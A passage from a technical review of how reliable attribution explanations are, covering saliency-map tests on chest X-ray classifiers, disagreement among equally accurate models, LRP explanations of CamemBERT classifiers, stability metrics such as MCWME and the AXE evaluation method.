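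Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without a trained model. Integrated Gradients also preserves outlines, because it multiplies the averaged gradients by the image's difference from the baseline. After randomisation, its maps still looked like the original image, but the signs of the scores had changed. The Spearman correlation with the original map therefore fell to about zero for signed scores but stayed high for absolute values.

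Arun and colleagues ran cascading randomisation on InceptionV3 and set a pass threshold for each explainer. The threshold is the average SSIM across 50 random pairs of heatmaps, each pair showing the trained network's maps for two different X-rays. An explainer passes if full randomisation brings the SSIM with the original map below this threshold, meaning that randomising the weights changes the map more than switching to a different X-ray does on average.

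| Explainer | Pneumothorax: SSIM after randomisation | Pneumothorax: threshold | Pneumonia: SSIM after randomisation | Pneumonia: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Smooth IG | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
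| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

Five explainers failed on pneumothorax, and two, Integrated Gradients and XRAI, failed on pneumonia.

Some of these pass/fail results are fragile. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and Guided Backprop by 0.004. Grad-CAM's threshold was estimated from 50 pairs with a reported spread of 0.106, so its sampling error is about 0.015, three times the margin. The reported spreads may also be wrong, because the published table lists identical spreads for the randomised maps and the thresholds for all eight explainers on pneumothorax.

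The threshold is also easier to pass for explainers whose maps look alike for every patient. After randomisation, Guided Grad-CAM passed on pneumonia with an SSIM of 0.494, while gradient saliency failed on pneumothorax with an SSIM of 0.250, even though its maps had changed far more.

This may help explain why Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM pass here but failed the original test. Guided Backprop's maps also stayed above the threshold until Arun and colleagues had randomised the very last layer. The similarity measure also matters. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed overall, but its maps changed about as little by SSIM as those of the two explainers they rejected.

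### Agreement between trained networks

To measure repeatability, Arun and colleagues compared the heatmaps that the two InceptionV3 networks produced for the same X-ray. To measure reproducibility, they compared InceptionV3's heatmaps with DenseNet121's. They used an SSIM of 0.5 as the lower baseline and the agreement between two separately trained U-Nets or RetinaNets as the higher one.

| Average SSIM | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
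|---|---|---|
| Best repeatability | XRAI, 0.643 | XRAI, 0.836 |
| Worst repeatability | SmoothGrad, 0.176 | SmoothGrad, 0.270 |
| Best reproducibility | XRAI, 0.487 | XRAI, 0.754 |
| Worst reproducibility | Gradient saliency, 0.169 | SmoothGrad, 0.184 |
| Two U-Nets or two RetinaNets | 0.976 | 0.802 |

Changing the architecture usually reduced agreement further. Only XRAI's repeatability on pneumonia exceeded the higher baseline.

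The next table shows how each explainer did against the lower baselines, with the pneumothorax result first and the pneumonia result second.

| Explainer | Localises better than the average picture | Passes weight randomisation | Repeatability above 0.5 | Reproducibility above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | No, no | No, yes | No, no | No, no |
| SmoothGrad | No, no | No, yes | No, no | No, no |
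| Integrated Gradients | No, no | No, no | No, no | No, no |
| Smooth IG | No, no | No, yes | No, no | No, no |
| Grad-CAM | No, no | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| XRAI | Yes, yes | No, no | Yes, yes | No, yes |
| Guided Backprop | No, no | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No, no | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | No, yes |

No explainer passes everything on either dataset. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM miss only the localisation criterion, and XRAI misses only weight randomisation.

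### XRAI and the untrained network

XRAI had the best repeatability in the study on both datasets, but it failed the randomisation test on both.

| Two XRAI maps | SSIM, pneumothorax | SSIM, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two trained InceptionV3 networks | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Same X-ray, trained InceptionV3 and trained DenseNet121 | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Same X-ray, InceptionV3 before and after randomisation | 0.814 | 0.723 |
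| Different X-rays, one trained InceptionV3 | 0.631 | 0.646 |

For pneumothorax, the trained network's attribution maps were more similar to those of a network with random weights than to those of a second trained network. The random network had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Maps of the same patient from the two trained networks were also barely more similar than maps of two different patients from one network.

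XRAI's design probably explains much of this. It scores whole regions of the X-ray, so two maps of the same X-ray can share many outlines even if the networks have nothing in common. Arun and colleagues suggest that merging small regions into larger ones makes XRAI less sensitive to differences between networks. Large flat patches may also raise SSIM in general, which would explain why maps of different patients score above 0.6.

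Arun and colleagues describe XRAI as invariant to the trained weights, but their other results contradict this. On both datasets, XRAI located disease significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. On pneumonia, XRAI maps from two trained networks also agreed more than maps from a trained and a random network (0.836 versus 0.723). However, an explainer can get a high repeatability score without responding much to training.

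### Weak points in the design

Arun and colleagues chose the SSIM baseline of 0.5 as the midpoint between no structural similarity and identical structure, but it doesn't correspond to chance. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps with random noise, the average SSIM was 0.0003. For XRAI, however, 0.5 is too low, since maps of two different patients exceed it.

The thresholds from the randomisation test, which measure how similar an explainer's maps are for different patients, were already available and would have been a better baseline. XRAI's repeatability on pneumothorax exceeds its threshold by only 0.012. SmoothGrad falls below its threshold on both datasets, so its maps for the same patient from two networks were less similar than its maps for different patients from one network.

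Each repeatability score is based on only two trained networks. The reported spread, such as 0.643 ± 0.092, describes variation between X-rays and doesn't show how a third network would have compared. Having only two networks may explain an odd result on pneumothorax, where explanations from both SmoothGrad and Smooth IG agreed more between architectures than within one. Both explainers also add random noise to the image, so some of the disagreement could come from the explainer seed.

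The main text describes the repeated networks as "randomly initialized", but according to the supplement, all the classifiers started from weights trained on ImageNet. Only the replaced final layer would have started from random weights. The two InceptionV3 networks therefore shared most of their weights before training on X-rays, and networks trained from scratch might agree less.

The comparison with U-Nets is unfair for a different reason. A U-Net learns to reproduce a given outline, so two good ones should produce nearly the same picture, whereas a classifier is not given a target heatmap. U-Net outputs are also mostly black, and SSIM counts matching black areas as agreement. About 77% of the pneumothorax test images show no pneumothorax. For each of these, two correct U-Nets would produce blank pictures with an SSIM of 1, which would raise the average if it includes them.

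Arun and colleagues accept that explanations need not match across models, and they assume that the models classify about equally well. The AUCs support that assumption, but two networks with similar AUCs can still give the same patient different diagnoses, and Arun and colleagues do not describe excluding X-rays on which the networks disagreed. Whether equally accurate models should share an explanation is a separate question, which researchers have studied more closely in language models.

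### The earlier version

The same team's shorter 2020 paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, used only the pneumonia data and five explainers. It compared maps by Spearman correlation and measured localisation by the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two areas.

Grad-CAM's maps agreed best across architectures in that paper and also changed most when the weights were randomised. The best explainer in this version therefore does not show the conflict between the two criteria that was so clear for XRAI. XRAI again changed little under randomisation. Gradient saliency and Smooth IG also changed too little, but they passed the later SSIM-based test on the same dataset.

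The short paper also included a version of the shuffled-label test. The researchers randomly flipped the diagnoses, retrained the network and compared the Dice scores. Grad-CAM again changed the most.

### Later studies of agreement between models

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) tested repeatability on 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema (excess fluid). They repeatedly trained a DenseNet-121, changing only the random seed or the order of the training images. Accuracy stayed around 75% to 76%. They explained the predictions with SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

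Instead of comparing heatmaps directly, they trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a heatmap. If its accuracy is $M$, the consistency of the two networks' explanations is

$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

Consistency is 100% if the classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. Watson and colleagues report an average of about 33%, which corresponds to a classifier accuracy of 83.5%.

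This measure is very strict. If one network's heatmaps were always slightly brighter in one corner, the classifier could identify them every time, and consistency would be zero even though a radiologist would see no difference. Watson and colleagues also measured the classifier's accuracy on its own training data, where it can do well by memorising examples because each heatmap has thousands of pixels. Their check, which compared a network with itself, can't detect this problem because no classifier can tell identical heatmaps apart.

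They contrast the 33% with 94% for support vector machines, an older type of model, but the 94% comes from handwritten digits. Standard support vector machine training also has a single best solution, whatever the order of the data, so high agreement is expected.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found more agreement when it trained each of several architectures from ten random seeds to predict judgements of image authenticity. Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent within each architecture, and LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85. The LIME figure may be inflated for the same reason as XRAI's scores, since LIME also scores patches of the image and two networks can share the same patches.

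Explanations may agree more when they are compared by region instead of by pixel. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that heatmaps vary with the training seed, but compares models by how they rank whole regions of the image. Most of these comparisons gave stable results across training seeds. In brain imaging, *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* describes relevance scores for whole brain regions as robust over 20 training runs, each with a different sample of the data. A doctor who only needs to know which lung the network relied on could accept regional agreement, even if the pixels differ.

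Another team, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), repeated the four-part test on X-rays of arms and hands in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*. They replaced the most arbitrary baseline, the one for repeatability and reproducibility, with the average overlap between boxes that three radiologists drew around abnormalities such as fractures. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the total area covered.

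| Overlap | Lowest explainer | Highest explainer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | SmoothGrad, 0.427 | Integrated Gradients, 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Reproducibility | SmoothGrad, 0.250 | XRAI, 0.502 | 0.613 |

By this standard, the best explainer's repeatability is not far below that of human experts, a more favourable result than in the comparison with U-Nets. The comparison with radiologists is still imperfect, because they marked abnormalities rather than the parts of the image the network used, which the heatmaps marked.

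No explainer met all four criteria here either, but XRAI passed the weight test and Smooth IG failed it. An earlier conference abstract by the same team, *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023), reported the opposite result for both. The 2024 abstract does not explain the reversals. They suggest that the outcome of the weight test depends heavily on how researchers apply it, so XRAI's failures on chest X-rays may not reflect a flaw in XRAI itself.

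Assessments of XRAI are mixed elsewhere too. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* praises XRAI's maps of brain scans and COVID-19 chest X-rays as focused and clinically interpretable, but in one of the paper's numerical tests, random masks sometimes beat established explainers.

### Localisation by equally accurate networks

Networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in which areas their heatmaps highlight. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Averaged over 14 findings, the DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.847 and the transformer 0.837. The researchers then checked whether the brightest point of each Grad-CAM map fell inside the area marked by radiologists.

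| Share of brightest points inside the marked area | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.487 | 0.188 | Not measured |
| Stanford, findings with a radiologist benchmark | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 0.327 | 0.224 | Not measured |

The result also depended on the disease. On NIH images, DenseNet-121's maps located an enlarged heart 96% of the time, while the brightest point of the transformer's maps never fell on a pneumothorax.

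Grad-CAM may account for part of the gap, since it was designed for convolutional networks. On the transformer, its maps agreed poorly with those of LIME and SHAP, which agreed better with each other. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used LIME and SHAP to interpret the transformer. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, a study of drowning diagnoses from scans of dead bodies, reports a similar spread among convolutional networks. The overlap between heatmaps and human annotations was 0.48 for AlexNet, 0.34 for VGG16 and 0.14 for a third network, whose coarse maps covered far more than the annotated area.

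In Chapagai and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test on both networks. After they randomised only the final layer, the average Spearman correlation with the original maps was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and -0.13 for the transformer. For DenseNet-121, the arithmetic makes this result almost inevitable. Apart from a constant factor, Grad-CAM is the positive part of

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v), \qquad \sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

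where $A_k$ is feature map $k$, with $H \times W$ cells, and $w_{kc}$ is its weight in the final layer for finding $c$. The class score is $z_c$, and $b_c$ is a constant added to it. Random weights turn the map into a random mixture of feature maps, so it has to change. Passing the test confirms that the map depends on the network's weights, but a map can do that and still mark the wrong place.

In the second equation, the map summed over the whole image equals the class score minus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map only shows where in the image the score came from, so it is not independent evidence about the decision.

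### Heatmaps and wrong diagnoses

Radiologists might still use heatmaps to catch mistakes if wrong diagnoses came with implausible maps. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether they do by measuring enrichment, which is the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5.

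Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, depending on the network and the site. At NIH, enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones no better than chance for DenseNet-121 (AUC 0.484) and barely better for the transformer (0.524). Each network's own confidence separated them better, with AUCs of 0.646 and 0.660 respectively. The explainer may still be working correctly, because when a network confidently mistakes a shadow in the lung for disease, a faithful map highlights that shadow, which lies in the chest just as a real lesion would.

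Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI*, looked for the opposite problem, heatmaps that stay the same when the diagnosis changes. They altered medical images subtly and measured how strongly changes in the prediction correlated with changes in the heatmap. The correlations were low for commonly used saliency methods. The same team's *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* reports that such alterations lowered the AUC of a commercial prototype by 8.6% without affecting its heatmaps, so a radiologist could not have detected the drop from the heatmaps.

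A heatmap check calibrated at one hospital may not help at another. At NIH, DenseNet-121's flags with more concentrated maps (higher enrichment) were slightly more likely to be wrong, after adjusting for the model's confidence. In Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so adding enrichment to an error detector calibrated at NIH made the detector worse there. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to a different mix of diseases. Keeping the more confident half of the flags in Hanoi cut the share of false positives from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it to 50%.

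## Equally accurate language models with different explanations

Arun and colleagues compared only two networks with the same architecture, and the two may have disagreed about some diagnoses. Researchers at UCLouvain in Belgium made a stricter comparison with text classifiers. They trained 200 models, kept those that were about equally accurate, and explained only texts to which all the remaining models gave the same label.

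### Many good models for the same data

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how very different models can fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Researchers also call this model multiplicity, and they call a group of such models a Rashomon set. For example, suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly always equal. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ then make nearly the same predictions, but the first ignores $x_2$, the second uses only $x_2$, and the third gives $x_2$ a negative weight.

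Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied how explanations differ between models that perform about equally well. For a simple kind of linear model, they showed that correlated features widen the range of weights that near-optimal models can have, so a feature's score can more easily change sign between models. They then trained models on three tables of credit and insurance data. One set contained 100 models that differed only in the training seed. Another contained the 36 best of 1,224 models with different designs, settings and seeds. They used Shapley values to explain predictions for 1,000 people, with the same random samples for every model so that the explainer's sampling did not cause differences between explanations.

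| Share of model pairs (%) | Different top three features, seed only | Different top three features, best 36 models | A top-five feature changes sign, seed only | A top-five feature changes sign, best 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51 | 79 | 9 | 55 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36 | 60 | 10 | 29 |
| Safe Driver | 43 | 77 | 0.6 | 24 |

The first two columns also count a pair as different if the features match but one of them has the opposite sign. On two of the three datasets, disagreement between the models' predictions for a person was almost uncorrelated with disagreement between their explanations, so a lender could not use differing predictions as a warning of differing explanations.

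Brunet and colleagues averaged over every pair of models, including pairs that reached different decisions. If a lender accepted half of all applicants, two models would disagree on 4% to 13% of applicants, depending on the dataset and set of models. These disagreements may account for some of the differences between explanations.

### Two hundred classifiers

The UCLouvain design removes such cases. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 French articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, half news and half opinion. They started with CamemBERT, a language model already trained on a large body of French text. It has 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They fine-tuned it 200 times, each time continuing its training on 8,000 of the articles to produce a news-or-opinion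 classifier. The training seed determined the initial weights of the classification layers, the order of the articles, and which neurons the training procedure temporarily switched off to prevent overfitting.

| Step | Cause of disagreement that it removes |
|---|---|
| Give every model the same architecture, training articles and settings | Different designs or data |
| Keep only models whose accuracies do not differ significantly | Some explanations come from worse models |
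| Explain only texts that all of these models label alike | The explanations are for different answers |
| Use an explainer without random sampling | The explainer's own noise |

Any disagreement that remains must come from the weights the models learned, or from how the explainer responds to those weights.

To check for equal accuracy, Bogaert and colleagues compared the best accuracy $a$ and the worst accuracy $b$ in a set of models, measured on $n = 1{,}000$ test articles:

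$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n}}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

They treat the models as equivalent if $z$ is below 1.96. All 200 models ranged from 93.1% to 96.6% in accuracy, which is too wide a range to pass. The 100 most accurate ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%, which gives a $z$ of 1.94 and just passes. The standard formula for comparing two proportions has an extra factor of 2 under the root, which lowers the value to 1.37. Both formulas assume that the two models classified separate samples of articles, but they classified the same 1,000. A test designed for paired results would be stricter, and would find the gap of 12 articles significant if the two models labelled fewer than 38 articles differently.

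### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The explainer is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards through the network. In a simple version, each neuron's share goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron's value of 10 is the sum of 6 from one input and 4 from another, those inputs receive 60% and 40% of its share. Loncour (2025), in *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, gives the general constraint, which is that the total stays the same in every layer:

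$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(l+1)} = \sum_d R_d^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

$R_d^{(l)}$ is the share of the output assigned to neuron $d$ in layer $l$. Layer 1 is the input, so the scores of the input tokens (words or pieces of words) add up to the output. Some layers do more than add up their inputs, and versions of LRP differ in how they handle these layers. Bogaert and colleagues used a version that is designed for transformers and always returns the same scores for the same model and text.

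They chose two short news texts of about 50 tokens each and produced 100 explanations of each text. They repeatedly divided these explanations into two groups of 50, joined each group into one long list of scores, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the lists, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other for the 100 most accurate models, and 0.15 and 0.39 for all 200 models. Removing the less accurate models hardly changed the result, so differences in accuracy were probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

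Two texts are a very small sample, and the correlations differ a lot between them. Another news article gives an example of low agreement. Three models with different seeds all correctly classified it as news, but the explanations for two of them highlighted mainly punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the explanation for the third highlighted political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union".

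### Agreement with the average explanation

For a text of $n$ words and $m$ models, let $a_{s,w}$ be the score of word $w$ in the explanation of model $s$. In *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2024), Bogaert and Standaert proposed measures borrowed from signal processing:

$$S = \operatorname{Var}_w\big(\operatorname{mean}_s a_{s,w}\big), \qquad N = \operatorname{mean}_w\big(\operatorname{Var}_s a_{s,w}\big), \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{S}{N}$$

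The signal $S$ is large if the average explanation gives some words much higher scores than others. The noise $N$ is large if the same word gets very different scores from model to model.

Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) showed in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* that this signal-to-noise ratio can miss obvious disagreement. The table illustrates this with two invented pairs of explanations for a four-word text.

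| | One model | The other model | SNR | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Pair B | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.25 | -1 |

In pair A, both explanations rank the first and third words highest. In pair B, they rank opposite words highest, but the ratio is the same as in pair A because the averages and the spread for each word are the same. Correlation detects this difference, but not that every score in pair A is 0.2 higher for one model than for the other, so the 2025 paper recommends also plotting the spread of scores for each word.

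Their preferred measure is the mean correlation with the mean explanation (MCWME). It compares each model's explanation with an average that excludes it:

$$\rho_s = \operatorname{corr}\big(a_s,\; \bar a_{-s}\big), \qquad \bar F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\operatorname{arctanh}(\rho_s), \qquad \text{MCWME} = \tanh(\bar F)$$

Here $\bar a_{-s}$ is the average of other models' explanations. The 2025 paper averages 90 of the 100 explanations and compares the other 10 with the result, rotating through all of them, while later work leaves out one at a time. The arctanh function converts the correlations to a scale on which they are closer to a bell curve. With $\hat\sigma$ as their standard deviation on that scale, an approximate 96% confidence interval is

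$$\Big[\tanh\big(\bar F - 2\hat\sigma/\sqrt m\big),\; \tanh\big(\bar F + 2\hat\sigma/\sqrt m\big)\Big]$$

MCWME values look higher than correlations between pairs of models because MCWME compares each explanation with an average, which removes most of the noise from one of the two explanations being compared. If every explanation is a shared pattern plus independent noise with the same variance across models, and the explanations from any two models correlate at $\rho$, then MCWME is about $\sqrt{\rho}$ when there are many models. The earlier correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 would then correspond to MCWME values of about 0.39 and 0.65 for the same explanations.

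An average explanation can also hide groups of models that rely on different features. If half the models relied on punctuation and half on political nouns, the average would highlight both and would not match any actual model. Bogaert and colleagues leave the search for such groups to future work.

They also compared ordinary fine-tuning with training only the classification layers while keeping the rest of CamemBERT frozen. For a 51-word text, they kept the seven highest-scoring words of each explanation. Across 100 seeds, these included only 10 different words for the partly frozen models, but most of the text for the fully fine-tuned models. This supports the idea that the disagreement comes from the learned weights, since models that share more weights have more similar explanations.

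### Context, class and task

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used the same design to find out when explanations disagree most. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, the model on which CamemBERT is based, on English texts. Their first task was artificial and had 10,000 ten-word sentences, with the name "John" in every sentence of one class and "James" in every sentence of the other. They kept 100 models, all with 100% test accuracy, and computed MCWME for 80 texts.

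Agreement was almost perfect, and LRP gave a high score only to the name. The researchers knew the correct explanation, so the result is evidence that LRP can be faithful when a single word decides the class. Shuffling the words of every sentence and retraining the models lowered agreement slightly, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one of the texts.

Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. LRP can score only words that are present, and agreement for this class fell to about 0.7. They note that this is still far above the roughly 0 for random explanations. The highest scores tended to fall at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. This may be because all the models started from the same pre-trained weights and retained some of the same behaviour.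 If so, an MCWME of 0.7 on an ordinary text may partly reflect word position rather than shared evidence for the class.

The largest difference in agreement was between two realistic tasks. Models reached 99.8% accuracy when sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics, and about 96% when separating French news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues attribute the difference in agreement to vocabulary, which separates the two sciences more clearly than it separates news from opinion. But the tasks also differed in language, starting model and text length (148 tokens on average against 339), and the researchers acknowledge that length and language could matter. In an earlier thesis, Loncour found that length affects agreement. Loncour also compared the news task with one using French film reviews, and concluded that a task's difficulty was not linked to the stability of its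 explanations.

### Equal accuracy without equal computation

Two classifiers that each get 96% of 1,000 articles right make 40 mistakes each, so they disagree about 80 articles if none of their mistakes overlap. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 100 such CamemBERT models, describes an opinion article that 43 models classified as opinion and 57 as news. The study calls its models functionally equivalent, but that term normally means giving the same output for every possible input, which these models did not do.

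Using only texts with a unanimous label removes such cases from the comparison, but it probably also favours easier texts. It does not make the models equivalent. As with the prediction-invariance filter, models that give the same label can differ greatly in confidence, and models with the same confidence can still reach that label in different ways.

The different explanations of the news article therefore have at least two possible causes. The third model may have relied on political nouns while the others relied on punctuation, in which case LRP's explanations were accurate for all three. Or all three may have used similar combinations of words, and LRP may have divided the credit differently. Bogaert and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting that one score per word may be too simple a format for a model that uses relationships between words. The test with "John" and "James"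 does not settle this, because a single word decided the class. Researchers could delete the political nouns from the article and check whether the third model's confidence falls more than that of the others.

### Should the explanations agree?

Bogaert and colleagues worry that explanations can become arbitrary. They imagine an automated court judgment for which equally good models provide many different explanations. Giving the person on trial only one of them would be partly arbitrary, even if it sounded plausible. They argue that researchers must measure this variation, because if every explanation were equally likely, there would be no reason to choose one over another. They do not conclude that all variation is bad.

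Brunet and colleagues give a similar example, in which a lender tells an applicant that existing lines of credit counted against them, although a trivially different model would have counted the same credit in their favour. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several models to make explanations more consistent. This works best if the lender also uses the combined model to make decisions, because otherwise the applicant receives an explanation of a model that was not used to decide their case.

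A simpler model also avoids the problem. Bogaert and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the use of adjectives and first-person pronouns. Training it always produces the same solution, so its explanations never vary, but its accuracy was 88.9%, well below CamemBERT's.

Opponents of this view want explanations to show how equally accurate models differ. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, call this requirement model relativism. If one of two equally accurate lending models uses the applicant's sex and the other does not, identical explanations would hide the best reason for choosing between them. Rawal and colleagues also criticise tests that reward the same explanation for every model, such as those that check only whether an explanation ranks the features in the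 correct order. Such a test gives an explanation the same mark whether a linear model's weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3.

Brunet and colleagues note that explanations may vary because they are faithful to different models, but that an explanation has little value to a user who does not know how long the current model will stay in use. Both points seem right, and they suggest that whether the variation is a problem depends on who receives the explanation. A developer choosing among 100 models needs to see how they differ. A loan applicant sees only one explanation, which may be accurate for the model that refused the loan. But if the applicant spends a year paying off debts because of it, the lender may have retrained the model by the time they reapply. A lender should therefore tell applicants that the explanation applies to one version of its model, and ideally how much the explanation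 changes when the model is retrained.

People's explanations vary too. In the 2026 CamemBERT study, 42 French speakers classified ten short texts and highlighted the words that had influenced them. When the comparison included every word, the models' explanations had an MCWME of about 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion, whereas people agreed more about opinion. People also agreed more than the models did on the single most important word. Bogaert and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations were not systematically more variable than people's. This makes the models' variation less surprising, but it doesn't show which explanation to act on.

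### AXE

If explanations should differ between models, agreement cannot be the test of a good one. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose AXE, which tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. It works on tables of data as follows:

1. Take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring their signs, from the explanation of person $i$.
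2. Find the $k$ people in the dataset who are most similar to person $i$ on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output $m(x_i)$ for person $i$. Call this prediction $\hat y_i$.

The score for a dataset of $\nu$ people is the share of correct predictions:

$$\text{AXE} = \frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{\nu} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = m(x_i)\big]$$

The search should exclude person $i$, but the published steps do not exclude them. Otherwise each person can be their own nearest neighbour, and with $k = 1$ almost any explanation would get a perfect score.

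Four explainers gave conflicting explanations for one patient whom a neural network classified as diabetic. With five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. Each score is a share of only five people, so a single neighbour changes it by 0.2.

Rawal and colleagues also tested AXE against an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The attacked models discriminate by race or sex when they process real people's data, but use a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations hide the discrimination. The attack does not affect AXE, which uses only real people's data. For all ten attacked models, AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature higher (0.955 to 1.000) than those that named a harmless one (0.680 to 0.765). Two older measures, which alter features and record the change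 in the model's output, failed in 10 of 20 comparisons.

The test was easy for AXE because the protected feature alone determined the models' decisions, so neighbours that matched on that feature nearly always had the same output. Real models usually combine many features, some of them correlated.

Correlated features are a more basic problem for AXE, which uses only the dataset, the model's outputs and the explanation. If two models give the same output for every person in the dataset, AXE must give any explanation the same score for both, however differently they work. In the earlier example, one network relied on fever and the other on the white-cell count. If the two signs always occurred together, AXE would give an explanation that names fever the same score for both networks. It therefore cannot enforce model relativism for models that make the same predictions in different ways, although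 Rawal and colleagues say explanations should reveal such differences. A hospital would need to run the two networks on a patient with a fever and a normal cell count to tell them apart.

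## Generalisability when training data are left out

The CamemBERT classifiers all trained on the same 8,000 articles, whereas Fel and colleagues varied the training data. They argue that a good explanation of an example should stay much the same when that example is removed from the training set. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which retells this work, illustrates the idea with pandas. If a network recognises pandas by the dark patches around their eyes, the explanation of a panda photograph should highlight those patches whether or not the network trained on that photograph. If the explanation depends on whether the network trained on the photograph, the network may have memorised something peculiar to it.

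### Algorithmic stability

The idea comes from learning theory. In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff defined a learning algorithm as uniformly stable if changing one training example can hardly affect its errors. With $f_D$ as the model trained on dataset $D$, and $\ell$ as a measure of error, the condition is

$$\sup_{x}\,\big|\ell(f_D(x), y) - \ell(f_{D'}(x), y)\big| \le \xi$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by at most one example. The constant $\xi$ should be small.

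An algorithm that always predicts the average of its training values, which lie between 0 and 1, is very stable, because removing one of 1,000 values moves the average by at most 0.001. An algorithm that copies the answer of the most similar training example is much less stable, because removing an example can completely change the prediction for that example. A stable algorithm depends little on any single example, so its errors on the training data are a good guide to its errors on new data.

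Retraining a model can change its explanations without changing its predictions. In the earlier example of fever and white-cell count, removing one patient and retraining could produce a network that makes the same diagnoses but relies on the other sign, so its attributions differ. Fel and colleagues therefore compare the explanations themselves.

### The five-fold procedure

Removing one image at a time would mean training a new network for every image, or 60,000 networks for CIFAR-10. Fel and colleagues remove a fifth of the data at a time:

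1. Divide the dataset at random into five equal parts, called folds, $V_1$ to $V_5$.
2. Train five networks, where $f_i$ trains on every fold except $V_i$.
3. Compute the attribution of every image for every network.
4. For each image $x$ in fold $V_i$, compare the attribution from $f_i$, which did not train on $x$, with those from the four networks that did.

Each comparison produces a distance,

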